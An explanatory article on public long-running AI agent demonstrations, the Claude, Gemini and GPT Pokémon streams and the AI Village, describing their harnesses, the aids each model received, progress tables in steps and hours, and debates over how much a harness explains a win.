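# Long-running public demonstrations of AI agents: the Pokémon playthroughs and the AI Village

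## What was run, by whom and why

Claude Plays Pokémon and the AI Village are long-running public demonstrations of what AI language models do when left to work mostly on their own. Claude Plays Pokémon began in February 2025 on the live-streaming site Twitch, where a model from the company Anthropic plays *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 Game Boy game, a few button presses at a time. Independent developers followed with similar streams for Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models. The AI Village opened on 1 April 2025 and was still running in December 2026. In it, models from several companies each have a computer with an internet connection, talk in a group chat and work on goals such as raising money for charity or organising a park cleanup.

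### Models, agents and steps

A language model is a program that takes in text, and usually images, and produces text in reply. Its developers train it beforehand on a very large body of writing. Using it afterwards does not change it, so a model that plays a game for a month is the same at the end as at the start. David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who built the Pokémon stream, said in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that the game was a way to find out what each new model could already do. Some early coverage, including Sam Gutelle's *Anthropic is training its AI by having it play Pokemon on Twitch*, mistook the stream for a kind of training.

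A model by itself only responds to prompts. An agent is a model that a programmer has put in a loop so that it can act. *How the AI Village works*, by Adam Binksmith, describes one turn of this loop. The model receives a prompt describing its situation and replies in a fixed format with one action from a menu, such as clicking at certain coordinates or sending a message to the group chat. Software carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends the model a new prompt that includes it. The model then picks another action. Each turn is called a step, and the software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold.

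Viewers of the Pokémon stream can read the model's chain of thought as it plays. At each step, the model writes a short paragraph of reasoning, presses one or a few buttons, and looks at the screen again. In an example from Engadget, the model wrote that a wild Zubat, a bat-like creature, had appeared on the way to a particular square, and that fleeing would save resources.

A model's context window limits how much text and how many images it can take into account at once. Hours of screenshots and reasoning fill this window, so older material has to be dropped, and the model keeps no trace of it. Agents therefore write notes, which the harness shows them again later. A month-long run is a series of much shorter stretches, connected mostly by these notes.

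### The Pokémon streams

Hershey's job at Anthropic was to help customers build agents. Hershey started the Pokémon project on the side around June 2024, when the company released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other employees had tried something similar before. Progress was so slow that colleagues on the company's internal chat treated it as news when the character left the house and reached Professor Oak, the first errand in the game. Hershey spent an "ungodly number of hours" tinkering to get that far.

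Hershey tried the game again with each major model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, "you could squint and see signs of life", and Anthropic streamed the attempt on Twitch. The format had a famous precedent in Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 stream in which viewers played the same game together by typing button presses into the chat.

In *Pokémon Red*, the player steers a young trainer, seen from above, across a grid of squares. The trainer catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them to fight wild Pokémon or those of rival trainers. Battles are turn-based, and nothing moves until the player presses a button, which suits a model that writes a paragraph before every move. If all the trainer's Pokémon faint, the trainer loses some money and returns to the last Pokémon Center used, a free clinic. The game is therefore hard to lose permanently, although a player can waste any amount of time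 in it.

Roads, woods and caves connect the towns. Each of the game's eight gyms is a hall whose leader gives a badge to any trainer who wins a battle there. Accounts of the streams often mention Viridian Forest, a small maze of trees before the first gym, and Mt. Moon, a cave between the first and second gyms with several floors connected by ladders.

Besides earning badges, the player has to clear obstacles that only a certain item or technique removes, and often gets that item or technique by talking to the right person. For instance, a man called Bill, who lives in a cottage off the main route, gives the player a ticket for a ship. The ship's captain teaches the technique for cutting down small trees, one of which blocks the way to the third gym. Engadget reports that one of Claude's more promising early runs ended because the model never worked out that it had to talk to Bill.

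With eight badges, the player can go through a last cave to the Elite Four, four strong trainers whom the player must beat one after another without visiting a clinic in between. The Champion is the final opponent. A player who loses to any of the five must start again from the first. Beating the Champion ends the story, and this is what people mean when they say a model has finished the game. A child takes about 20 to 40 hours to get there.

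Claude already knew the names of the gym leaders and the order in which to face them from its general training. But Anthropic had not trained it specifically for the game, as developers have trained other systems on enormous amounts of play. Hershey wanted Claude to start with almost no preparation or guidance, but compromised, mainly because Claude read the screen so badly.

### The AI Village

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who had worked at OpenAI, came up with the idea for the Village. He proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal in its own way, and streaming the whole thing. AI Digest, a part of the nonprofit Sage that aims to help people understand AI, tried the format on a much smaller scale. According to *Season recap of the village*, the organisers' account of the first month, the Village began with four agents running for about two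 hours a day: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and o1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI.

AI Digest also changed the plan by giving the four agents one shared goal instead of one each. They were to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could, and they had a chat room for dividing up the work. Viewers could write in the same chat, and a week into the project Binksmith asked in *Introducing the AI Village* whether they would help the agents or hinder them. The agents have since had dozens of goals, including running competing merchandise stores, designing a psychology experiment on human volunteers and reducing global poverty. The organisers announce each goal in the chat, and occasionally let the agents choose their own.

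According to AI Digest's timeline, the Village's working day went from two hours to three on 18 July 2025 and to four on 22 October. A July 2026 version of the project's FAQ, AI Village's *Why subscribe?*, gives the hours as nine to five, Pacific time, every weekday. The organisers hope for a 24-hour run in future. The number of agents has also grown. Binksmith, writing on the project's blog, AI Village, counted seven in August 2025, and by June 2026 there were more than 15. In August 2026 Christine Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* put the number at 27. The organisers add new models from the leading companies as they come out and seldom retire old ones, because they want to see what habits and culture develop over a very long time.

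The Village is now larger again. On 5 December 2026, AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a profile of one of the agents, opened with a list of 64 names. The list has no labels, but it runs from recent arrivals back to GPT-5 and then moves on to agents that have left, so about 48 seem to be current. The hours are still nine to five, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, and the goal for the first days of December was "Maximize your own joy". If all 48 agents work the full day, they total 384 agent-hours a day, up from eight when four agents ran for two hours.

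Money has not been the main obstacle to running these demonstrations, at least by the standards of AI research. Computing and infrastructure for the AI Village cost about $3,700 a month in its first season, excluding developers' time, and around $10,000 a month in June 2026, shortly before its working day doubled.

### Why in public, and why for so long

Hershey and AI Digest had different reasons for choosing a long, open run, and the difference affects what each can show.

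Hershey wanted to learn how Claude would handle a very long job when its first plan failed, because Anthropic's customers were beginning to use it for jobs with many steps. A short test reveals little about this. Hershey could have made the game easier by writing out a route for Claude to follow, and Claude would probably have finished, but this would have measured only how well it follows instructions, which Anthropic already knew. The public stream came late in the project and was not its purpose. Hershey also acknowledged that the game was limited as a test, since a slightly better model might simply beat it, leaving little more to learn from it.

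AI Digest had the public in mind from the beginning. In the comments under *Season recap of the village*, one of the organisers says they hoped to reach groups including influencers, staff at AI companies and people who work on technology policy. In spring 2025, someone who wanted to see an AI operate a computer had to pay $200 a month for OpenAI's Operator and then think of something to ask it. The Village was free, and visitors could scroll back through everything that had happened. The organiser says the Village had a "single canonical village run" instead of many repeated experiments because they did not see it mainly as new research.

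The wish to make the agents watchable affected how they work. A reader suggested a text-only browser, which might have spared them a lot of trouble with buttons. The organiser replied that it would fail on many modern websites, and that mouse clicks on a screen are more interesting to watch and easier to follow.

Another commenter, who had briefed policymakers, objected that existing work already showed AI systems could do such things, and that policymakers would struggle to see what clumsy, harmless-looking agents had to do with serious risk. A few frightening demonstrations, the commenter argued, would do more in a three-minute meeting. The organiser replied that the Village was not advocacy, and asked for earlier examples of several leading models using computers together to pursue open-ended goals. The commenter offered OpenAI's hide-and-seek project, in which simulated players learned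 to use tools, but conceded that it did not involve computer use. The organiser seems to have had the stronger case on novelty, but the exchange did not settle whether the Village was a good way to inform policymakers.

The organiser also hoped the Village would reveal behaviour in natural surroundings that laboratory studies would miss, which is probably the best scientific argument for it. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, calls it "closer to a field site" than to a controlled experiment. The comparison seems to me only partly right if it implies that nobody disturbs the site, because the organisers set the goals and change which agents take part. A field site can show that something happens, but it is a poor place to find out how often or why. If one agent outdoes another in a single run, the reason may be a better model, an easier share of the work or help from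 a stranger.

### Who was watching

Engadget reports that 1.16 million people took part in Twitch Plays Pokémon in 2014, and Gutelle puts its viewers in the millions. Those figures do not measure the audience for Claude's stream, whose viewers, unlike those of the 2014 stream, could talk about the game but not play it.

Audience figures for the newer demonstrations are hard to find. One small indication is that a newsletter the agent Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from inside the Village had about 2,100 subscribers after a long effort to attract more, according to AI Digest. That is respectable for a newsletter but tiny compared with the 2014 audience. AI Digest never relied on people watching live, however. It also writes up striking episodes for journalists and social media, and many people have probably encountered the Village only through those write-ups.

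Viewers have access to an unusually complete record. Besides the live screens, AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* lists the chat logs and each agent's chain of thought and memory as open to anyone on the website. Even in the first month, which produced 60 hours of footage on five channels (four screens and the chat), the organisers needed automatic summaries to find patterns. In June 2026 Binksmith wrote that the team could highlight only a fraction of the agents' activity and failed to notice much of the rest.

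Even when a run was public, a person may not have checked what happened in it. A Claude model wrote many of the short histories on the Village's website, and these carry a warning that they may contain mistakes. They deserve less trust than an account by someone who has read the logs. Outside researchers have been able to read the logs themselves since June 2026, when AI Digest released more than a year of the agents' transcripts.

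## How the agents saw, acted and were helped

The Pokémon games in these streams run in an emulator, a program that imitates a Game Boy. The harness passes pictures and text from the emulator to the model and turns the model's replies into button presses. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the rest of a harness into four parts: standing instructions, helper agents the main model can call on for particular jobs, ready-made routines such as a route finder, and memory. Hershey and the developers who followed supplied very different amounts of each. Most of the pieces make up for something the model did badly, so a harness is a fair guide to its model's weaknesses.

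### One turn of the Claude loop

In the first version that Anthropic streamed, each turn began with a screenshot overlaid with a grid of coordinates and marks showing which squares the trainer could walk on. The harness also read facts from the emulated console's memory and added them as text: the name of the place, the trainer's exact position, money, badges, items, and each Pokémon's health and moves. The rest of the prompt held Claude's instructions, its notes and a record of recent turns.

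Claude then wrote its reasoning and called a tool. It could press buttons, singly or in a short sequence, or edit its notes. It could also give the navigator the coordinates of a square, and the navigator would work out the shortest route there and press the buttons.

A made-up but typical example is leaving the trainer's house at the start of the game. The trainer has just come downstairs and stands in a corner of the ground floor, at column 7, row 1. Claude looks at the screenshot, decides that a mat at the bottom of the room is the way out, reads the mat's position off the grid as column 3, row 7, and gives that position to the navigator. The harness finds a path round the furniture and walks the trainer along it. The new screenshot shows the trainer on the mat but still indoors, because the game needs one more press of Down. If Claude realises this, it presses Down and the next screenshot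 shows the town.

That is two steps if all goes well. If Claude had mistaken another object for the exit, the navigator would have walked the trainer there just as efficiently. The tool makes up for clumsy walking, especially the models' habit of trying to walk through walls, but it cannot correct a misread picture, and misreading was common. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon*, a comparison of the two streams from spring 2025, reports that without a refined harness, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all struggled to get out of the trainer's bedroom.

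The navigator had another limit. A commenter on the same comparison pointed out that it accepted only squares on the screen. A Game Boy screen shows ten squares by nine, so Claude needed some idea of the way before the tool could help. This may not have mattered much. *Research Notes* describes running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a basic version of the harness that Hershey had made public, and reports that with the navigator switched on, Claude "pretty much never used it".

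### Maps and helpers for Gemini

Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, started the Gemini stream on 28 March 2025. Zhang wrote in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) that Claude's framework had "many shortcomings" and that the aim was to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools. Zhang was trying to find out how much help the model needed, whereas Hershey had held help back.

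A Gemini turn follows the same order as a Claude turn: a screenshot, a grid, game data, reasoning and a button press. The main addition is a map that fills in as the trainer explores. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes it in an appendix. When a square comes into view, the harness records its coordinates and type, such as water, grass, a tree the trainer can cut down or a floor panel that sends the trainer sliding (a "spinner"). It also labels the exits to other maps and counts the trainer's visits to each square. Viewers saw the map as a small picture above the game, but Gemini received it only as text. Since the map starts blank, Zhang's instructions told Gemini to explore.

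The map compensates for two weaknesses in Gemini 2.5 Pro. First, the model could make little use of the Game Boy's pixels, though it did well on tests with real-world images. When Zhang removed the pictures for one part of the game, Gemini played roughly as well. This was an informal check in a single run, but it suggests that Gemini was relying mostly on text. Second, the model does not build up a picture of a place as it walks around. When viewers called the map cheating, Zhang replied that people form mental maps as they play and current models cannot. That seems a reasonable defence, but it does not make Gemini's run comparable with Claude's.

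Zhang also gave Gemini helper agents, which were other copies of Gemini with narrower instructions. One of them, the pathfinder, planned routes, a job that ordinary code did for Claude. It received the map as text and had to simulate a search in its reasoning, for instance by spreading outwards from the starting square one step at a time until it reached the target. It then checked the route against the map. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon*, Zhang added the pathfinder on 14 April 2025, and Gemini used it to solve a spinner maze in the Rocket Hideout, a criminal gang's base partway through the game. The pathfinder could plan across everything the trainer had explored, including areas off screen. Some of its routes were 50 actions long, and in extreme cases 150.

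The other specialist handled the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, the cave before the Elite Four. The player has to push boulders onto switches, and a careless push can leave a boulder stuck. Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles unaided when Zhang added this specialist to speed up the rest. Its instructions explained how boulders move and how to check a solution, but did not give the solutions. Gemini had written most of the instructions for both specialists.

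The helpers were the same model as the main Gemini, and they seem to have helped more by concentrating on one puzzle than by adding ability. The main Gemini also had goals, summaries and a hundred recent turns in its context. *Gemini 2.5* notes that the model could often solve a maze when asked to do it all at once, after failing to solve it piecemeal during play.

A third copy, Guidance Gemini, was meant to catch mistakes. Every 25 turns it reviewed the last 100 actions, criticised the play, pointed out apparent hallucinations and suggested what to do next. Zhang had considered and rejected using a published walkthrough, so the suggestions came from Gemini's memory of the game and were often wrong. Because Guidance Gemini had the same faulty memory as the player, it could reinforce mistakes as well as catch them. The harness also had Gemini maintain a ranked list of three goals to help it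 keep track of what it was doing.

Zhang kept changing the harness during the first run. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* describes the changes as general improvements rather than specific hints, except that Zhang told Gemini to speak twice to a gang member who had a key, which got around a bug in the original game. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon* reports that when Gemini was stuck in the Rocket Hideout, Zhang told it to stay on one floor and solve the maze there, which also looks rather like a hint. Gemini left the floor anyway. For the second run, which began on 22 May 2025, Zhang finalized the harness in advance and promised to step in only if a limitation of the system made progress impossible.

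### Letting the model build its own tools

In later runs, Gemini took over some of the tool-building from Zhang. From August 2025, when Gemini was playing *Yellow Legacy*, a fan-made revision of *Pokémon Yellow*, the harness no longer included the hand-written specialists. Instead, Gemini could define new helpers, run code and edit a notepad. Karten and colleagues, among them Zhang, report that it built its own route finders and battle advisers and revised a few of them throughout the run.

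Tools that a model makes for itself can also break in new ways. On 29 August 2025, Gemini was trying to fly to the Power Plant but kept overshooting in a menu. It deleted an older tool, wrote a new one to work the menu, and made a note to trust the new tool's output. The harness would run such a tool only if the field for buttons contained the word "tool", but Gemini put something else there. It was stuck for 1,003 turns, about three and a half hours.

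*Continual Harness* later automated Zhang's role. At intervals, a second call to the same model checks the recent record for signs of trouble, such as walking in circles or failed tool calls, and then rewrites the instructions, helpers, routines and notes while the game continues. This saved effort for strong models, but the weakest model tested did worse with the extra machinery than without it.

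Even the bare version of that harness includes a text map of the screen and a narrow margin around it, which marks open ground with a full stop, walls with a hash sign and people with an N. The researchers kept the map because models that read images still have trouble with fine spatial detail. It contains no route or list of objectives.

*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, by two long-time followers of the Claude stream, reports that a Gemini run of *Pokémon Blue* in early 2026 went further, doing without the minimap, the ready-made helpers and the data on which squares were passable. Gemini could still write programs to find its way. Whether that counts as help is debatable, but a model that writes its own route finder does more of the work than a model that is given one by the developer.

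### The GPT streams

Another independent developer streamed OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The announcement on OpenAI's forum, *Livestream*, describes o3 planning its moves, analysing the map and saving information to memory. The later GPT-5 stream was similar. Mein-MMO's *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week* reports that GPT-5 worked from screenshots and used a simplified minimap to remember places, while a side window listed its goals, items and Pokémon. Some harnesses also let the model pin markers to the map so that it can later recognise doors it has already tried.

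One forum member estimated that each o3 turn took in about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and produced about 1,500. At OpenAI's prices, the first 3,000 turns would have cost $1,080, or 36 cents a turn. These figures are an outsider's guess, but they give some idea of how much text a model can process for a single button press.

### How Claude's harness changed

Hershey changed the Claude harness between models, and not always in Claude's favour, though commentators often treat it as a fixed baseline for judging the others. It was much plainer than Zhang's first harness. The table combines an extract from the stream's change log, which Joshua Levine posted on the forum LessWrong, with the account in *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*.

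| Run | Change | What it meant for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Navigator supports Surf, the technique for crossing water | Routes can cross water |
| Opus 4.5 | Navigator treats spinner and teleport squares as blocked | Automatic routes no longer hit one by accident |
| Opus 4.5 | Harness waits for a spin to finish before taking the screenshot | Claude sees where the trainer ended up |
| Opus 4.5 | Navigator supports side entrances to gatehouses | More routes are open |
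| By Opus 4.7 | "Critic Claude" removed | No second model steps in when Claude is stuck |
| By Opus 4.7 | Visual hints and some general advice removed | Claude has to interpret more of the screen itself |
| By Opus 4.7 | Looser limits on note files | Claude has more freedom, and more room for mistakes |
| Opus 4.7 | Zoom tool added | Claude can enlarge part of the screen |
| Opus 4.7 | Stored screenshots added | Claude can compare a place with an earlier picture |
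| Opus 4.7 | Longer button sequences allowed, including repeated presses of A in menus and conversations | The same actions take fewer steps |

Much like Guidance Gemini, Critic Claude regularly reviewed the player's actions and tried to keep it from getting stuck. Removing Critic Claude made the test harder, while the spinner changes made it easier, though they fixed what was arguably a fault in the harness. Before those changes, the navigator could plot a route across a spinner and send the trainer sliding off, and according to the change log Claude had no way to realise what had happened.

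Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had both stalled in Victory Road, where they had trouble recognising the floor switches for the boulders, and the zoom tool looks like a response to that. Models often make out more detail in an enlarged picture, even though it contains no new information. Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming, but it needed the tool to tell which way the spinners' arrows pointed in the Rocket Hideout.

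Stored screenshots helped a little with memory. In Cerulean City, Opus 4.7 walked past the Pokémon Center because it mistook the blue-roofed building for a shop. When it later found the real shop, it was briefly confused, then checked a saved picture and worked out which building it had passed.

The longer button sequences may have mattered more than either tool. A viewer of the run argued that fleeing from wild Pokémon now took fewer steps, which left more of the context window for the puzzles. Another viewer objected that the change spoils comparisons with earlier runs, because progress charts for the stream count steps. This viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get equally far. Neither point can be settled, because nobody has run the older models through the game on the new harness.

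Some of the old help stayed in place, but Claude did not always use it. The harness marks passable squares even in Rock Tunnel, a cave that is dark for human players until they learn a technique called Flash. When Opus 4.7 had difficulty there, it left to get Flash, even though the marked squares made it unnecessary.

In 2026 Anthropic dropped nearly all of these aids in a separate run. The company's announcement of Claude Fable 5, quoted in *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, says the model beat *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of *Pokémon Red*, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". Earlier Claude models had struggled with that game even with extra tools. The blogger who repeated the run found that Fable 5 still had prior knowledge of the game, which no developer can easily remove. It had written down, 141 turns before receiving an item, which city to visit, whom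 to talk to and what to collect.

### One turn in the AI Village

An AI Village agent goes through the same kind of loop, but with a desktop computer instead of a Game Boy. According to Binksmith, its prompt begins with the organisers' description of its situation and tools, and a reminder of the current goal so that the details do not get lost. The agent's own notes follow, then recent messages from other agents, and the agent's latest actions and the thoughts that accompanied them. The prompt also includes the latest screenshot of its desktop.

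To rename a spreadsheet, for example, the agent clicks on the title. If the click works, the next screenshot shows the title ready to edit, and the agent types the new name in another turn. After about 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to consolidate, which means writing what it wants to keep into its notes and starting a fresh session.

The chat in an agent's prompt depends on which room the organisers have put it in. They usually split the Village into two rooms, #best for the most capable model from each leading developer and #rest for the others, partly to see how the strongest models behave without weaker ones distracting them.

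The agents get general tools rather than anything like the boulder helper, because their goals change almost every week and a tool for one would be useless for the next. Each agent has a Linux computer on which it can install whatever it likes, an email account that also lets it sign in to many websites, and an account on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It can run typed commands as well as click. If it has forgotten something, it can ask another model, which reads the full chat from the period in question. The agents must also use a tool to ask the organisers' permission before contacting strangers.

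Nearly all the agents use the same harness, but a few models needed something extra. The Gemini agents have two reminders that guard against mistakes they kept making. One is to look up an object's exact position on the screen before clicking on it. The other is never to combine two actions in one reply, such as clicking on a box and typing into it. The second rule makes sense if a click may miss, because the text would then go somewhere else.

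DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that cannot process images, has no graphical controls. It works through typed commands, uses a script for email, and sometimes asks another agent to do jobs that need a mouse. Binksmith says it "manages pretty well". As with Gemini on *Pokémon Blue*, the lack of images was less of a handicap than one might expect once the same information was available as text.

To test whether the Village's general harness was limiting its models, the organisers added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and ran it in a harness based on Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. Over four months they noticed no major difference between the two copies. Binksmith concludes that the Village harness is unlikely to limit the models much, at least compared with the best general-purpose alternatives.

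That is reassuring evidence against a large effect, but only weak evidence against a smaller one. There was one agent on each side, and the organisers, who miss much of what the agents do, relied on a general impression of competence instead of a score. A harness that made Opus 4.5 half as useful would probably have stood out over four months, but a ten per cent difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The comparison was also between two copies of a Claude model, so it does not show how well the Village harness suits Gemini or GPT models.

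Binksmith accepts that harnesses built for one purpose would do better at it, and gives the Pokémon streams as the example. The objection to using such harnesses in the Village is that they make success hard to interpret, since a good result may be due as much to a programmer who knows the game as to the model playing it.

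## How far each model got in Pokémon, and how much the harness explains

A Gemini model beat the Champion in May 2025. No Claude model did so until May 2026, although Claude's stream had started first. Much of that one-year gap is probably due to differences between the harnesses.

The table lists the main runs in the order they ended. A "strong" harness gives the model a text map of everywhere the trainer has been and ready-made helper agents. A "medium" harness has a map but leaves more of the work to the model. Claude's harness, which provides a marked-up screen, game data and a navigator, is "light", as are others that give about as much help. A "minimal" harness shows the model only screenshots, with no map or game data. The labels are rough because the developers of the best-known streams have not published their harnesses in full.

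| Ended | Model and game | Harness | Steps | Hours | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue* (March run) | Strong, changed during the run | 106,505 | 813 | Beat the Champion |
| May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Red* | Light | Over 215,000 | – | 3 badges |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue* (May run) | Strong, fixed | 36,801 | 406.5 | Beat the Champion |
| By August 2025 | o3, *Red* | Medium | 18,184 | – | Finished |
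| August 2025 | GPT-5, *Red* | Medium | 6,470 | – | Finished |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, *Red* | Light | – | – | No further than 3.7 Sonnet |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, *Crystal* | Medium | 24,178 | 424.5 | 16 badges, beat the hidden last boss |
| By December 2025 | GPT-5.1, *Crystal* | Medium | 9,454 | 108 | Finished |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, *Red* | Light | About 230,000 | – | 8 badges, stuck in Victory Road |
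| Early 2026 | Gemini, *Blue* | Light | – | – | Finished |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, *Red* | Light | About 30,000 to Victory Road | – | 8 badges, stuck in Victory Road |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, *Red* | Light, with new tools | – | – | Beat the Champion |
| By June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, *FireRed* | Minimal | – | – | Finished |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, *FireRed* | Minimal | – | – | Finished |

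### Three badges, then the first wins

Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 35,000 steps to win three badges in the run that Anthropic publicised when it released the model. On the public stream, it still had only three badges after about 215,000 steps in April 2025, according to Julian Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*. It had last made real progress nearly 100,000 steps and some 500 hours earlier, when it got the technique Flash.

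Anthropic restarted the stream with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Opus 4 also won three badges, and Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 got no further in the story. They reached this point faster than 3.7 Sonnet, but then spent months at the Rocket Hideout and the fourth gym without substantial help from Hershey.

Gemini 2.5 Pro started *Pokémon Blue*, which is almost the same game as *Red*, in March 2025 and finished on 2 May, after 813 hours and 106,505 steps. Its next run began later in May and took 406.5 hours and 36,801 steps. Some accounts, including *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026), mistakenly give the second run's 406 hours as the time for the first.

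The finished harness may not explain all of the halving in time, because Google had also updated the model between the two runs and Zhang had changed the instructions. As one example of the improvement, *Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini needed 17 attempts in the March run and five in the May run at the Safari Zone, a park where the trainer must find two items within 500 paces or pay to try again. The May run was faster overall even though Gemini went through the Seafoam Islands, a hard optional cave it had skipped before, and took seven tries to get past the Elite Four and the Champion.

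The step count for the March run may also be too low. According to Bradshaw, the counters on the stream were off for roughly the first 48 hours. Zhang later corrected the clock but not the steps, because it was unclear how many were missing. If the final total still omits those steps, it is about 6,700 too low, assuming the run's average pace.

OpenAI's models needed far fewer steps. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* gives 18,184 steps for o3 and 6,470 for GPT-5. The GPT stream then moved to *Pokémon Crystal*, a longer sequel with 16 badges and a hidden final opponent, the trainer Red. GPT-5.1 finished *Crystal* in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, about three times as long as a person takes.

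Zhang raced two Gemini models in *Crystal*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"* reports that Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat Red, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won only four badges. AIGazine reports that Gemini 3 Pro took about 24,178 turns, but also that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in about 42,108, which is hard to reconcile with four badges unless the number comes from a different run.

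Gemini 3 Pro's run lasted 424.5 hours and GPT-5.1's lasted 108, but these times may not be comparable, because the Gemini run continued until it had beaten Red and the GPT-5.1 run may have ended earlier. *The PokeAgent Challenge* also mentions a 173-hour completion by Gemini 3 Pro, which must be a different run, but does not name the game.

### Claude's long way round

Claude Opus 4.5, which began its run in late November 2025, was the first Claude model to get past the Rocket Hideout. It had taken about 230,000 steps by early 2026, shortly before Opus 4.6 replaced it.

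| Stage of the Opus 4.5 run | Steps (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Start of the game to Silph Co. | 29,000 |
| Silph Co., an office tower | 50,000 |
| Safari Zone | 8,000 |
| Cinnabar Mansion, a ruined house | 112,000 |
| Everything else, including Victory Road | 31,000 |

Two buildings account for 70 per cent of the total. Claude had to find one key in each, and spent weeks failing to find them. Opus 4.5 got through Mt. Moon in only about 1,000 steps, while 3.7 Sonnet had been lost there for days at a time.

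Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in roughly 30,000 steps, while Opus 4.5 needed at least 199,000, nearly seven times as many. Most of the difference must have come from those two buildings. Without them, the stages before Victory Road in the table add up to 37,000 steps for Opus 4.5, not much more than Opus 4.6 used for the whole distance. Opus 4.6 may have been only a little better at most of the game and much better at avoiding a few long delays. It then spent months in Victory Road, held up by the floor switches.

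Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game in May 2026. It lost narrowly to the Champion, bought healing items and came back to win. It may also have been lucky, because early in the run it threw away the item that teaches Dig, a technique for leaving a cave at once. Earlier Claude models had often used Dig when confused, which undid their work on whatever puzzle they were solving. Viewers disagreed about how much this mattered, and one thought Dig would only have slowed Opus 4.7 down, because its notes were good enough for it to solve the puzzles again. People who had watched the stream for a year considered Opus 4.7 a modest improvement on Opus 4.6. It happened to be better at the one thing that had kept Opus 4.6 from finishing, so the date of the win is a poor measure of the gap between the two models.

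Both later wins were on *FireRed*. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5's vision-only win in June 2026. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten the game with a vision-only harness, on the GPT stream. These two results are the most impressive but among the least documented, because neither company said how many steps or hours the wins took.

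"Vision-only" is also used loosely. For *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Qingze Hu, the blogger who repeated the start of Anthropic's run, examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses. Only one gave the model nothing but screenshots, and that harness had no memory and stopped after 100 turns. Some of the others were described as showing the model only the screen, but they also gave it coordinates from the emulator's memory.

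Hu's own harness really was limited to screenshots and the model's notes and summaries. With it, Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 steps, which cost $65.40. Hu estimated that the whole game would take tens of thousands of steps and cost a few thousand dollars. Hu based this on the game's clock, which had advanced 19 minutes in 2,000 steps, and on a complete human playthrough taking about 25 hours. But at that rate the game would take about 158,000 steps. With estimates this far apart, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic's complete run was quick or extremely slow.

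### Steps, hours and button presses

The average time per step differed between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's March run averaged 131 steps an hour (106,505 steps in 813 hours), or one every 27 seconds. GPT-5.1's *Crystal* run averaged 88 steps an hour (9,454 steps in 108 hours), or one every 41 seconds. GPT-5.1 used about an eleventh as many steps as Gemini, but between a seventh and an eighth as many hours.

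Which run ranks higher sometimes depends on the measure. Gemini 3 Pro's run on *Crystal* took a third fewer steps than Gemini 2.5 Pro's May run on *Blue* but 18 more hours, so a ranking by time alone would put it second. *Crystal* is the longer game, though, so Gemini 3 Pro was probably the better player whichever measure is used.

Measuring progress in steps favours a model that thinks for a long time before acting. Mein-MMO noticed that GPT-5 could take several minutes to name a Pokémon, which adds very little to its step count. Measuring it in hours favours a quick model, and the result also depends on how fast the company's servers are. Gemini 2.5 Flash needs more actions than the larger 2.5 Pro to make the same progress, but takes much less time over each one. *Gemini 2.5* gives its main results in hours for this reason.

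Neither measure shows how much the model does in one step. *Gemini 2.5* counts a whole sequence of button presses as one action, and warns that other projects may count differently. In Hu's run, Fable 5 pressed 3.3 buttons per step on average, so its 1,785 steps to the first badge come to about 5,900 presses. A model that pressed one button per step and won the same badge in 4,000 steps would need more than twice as many steps as Fable 5 but about a third fewer presses.

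The same problem affects the comparison between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which uses longer button sequences. Claude's navigator adds to the problem, because a single request can move the trainer across the screen.

A chart of steps to each milestone can make the same run look steady or erratic, depending on whether the milestone is entering a place or completing it. The choice matters because the game lets players do many tasks in more than one order, and Opus 4.7 often left a cave or building half finished and came back later.

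The number of steps is probably the most useful figure for judging whether one model has improved on another, provided that both used the same harness and could press the same number of buttons at a time. Few pairs of recorded runs meet both conditions.

### Whose win was it?

The argument over how much credit the harness deserved began before Gemini had finished the game. In April 2025, Google staff publicised Gemini's progress on social media. It had got nearly twice as far as Claude in about a third as many steps (68,000 against 215,000). One of the staff, Logan Kilpatrick, who led Google's AI Studio product, added that Claude had "a different agent harness".

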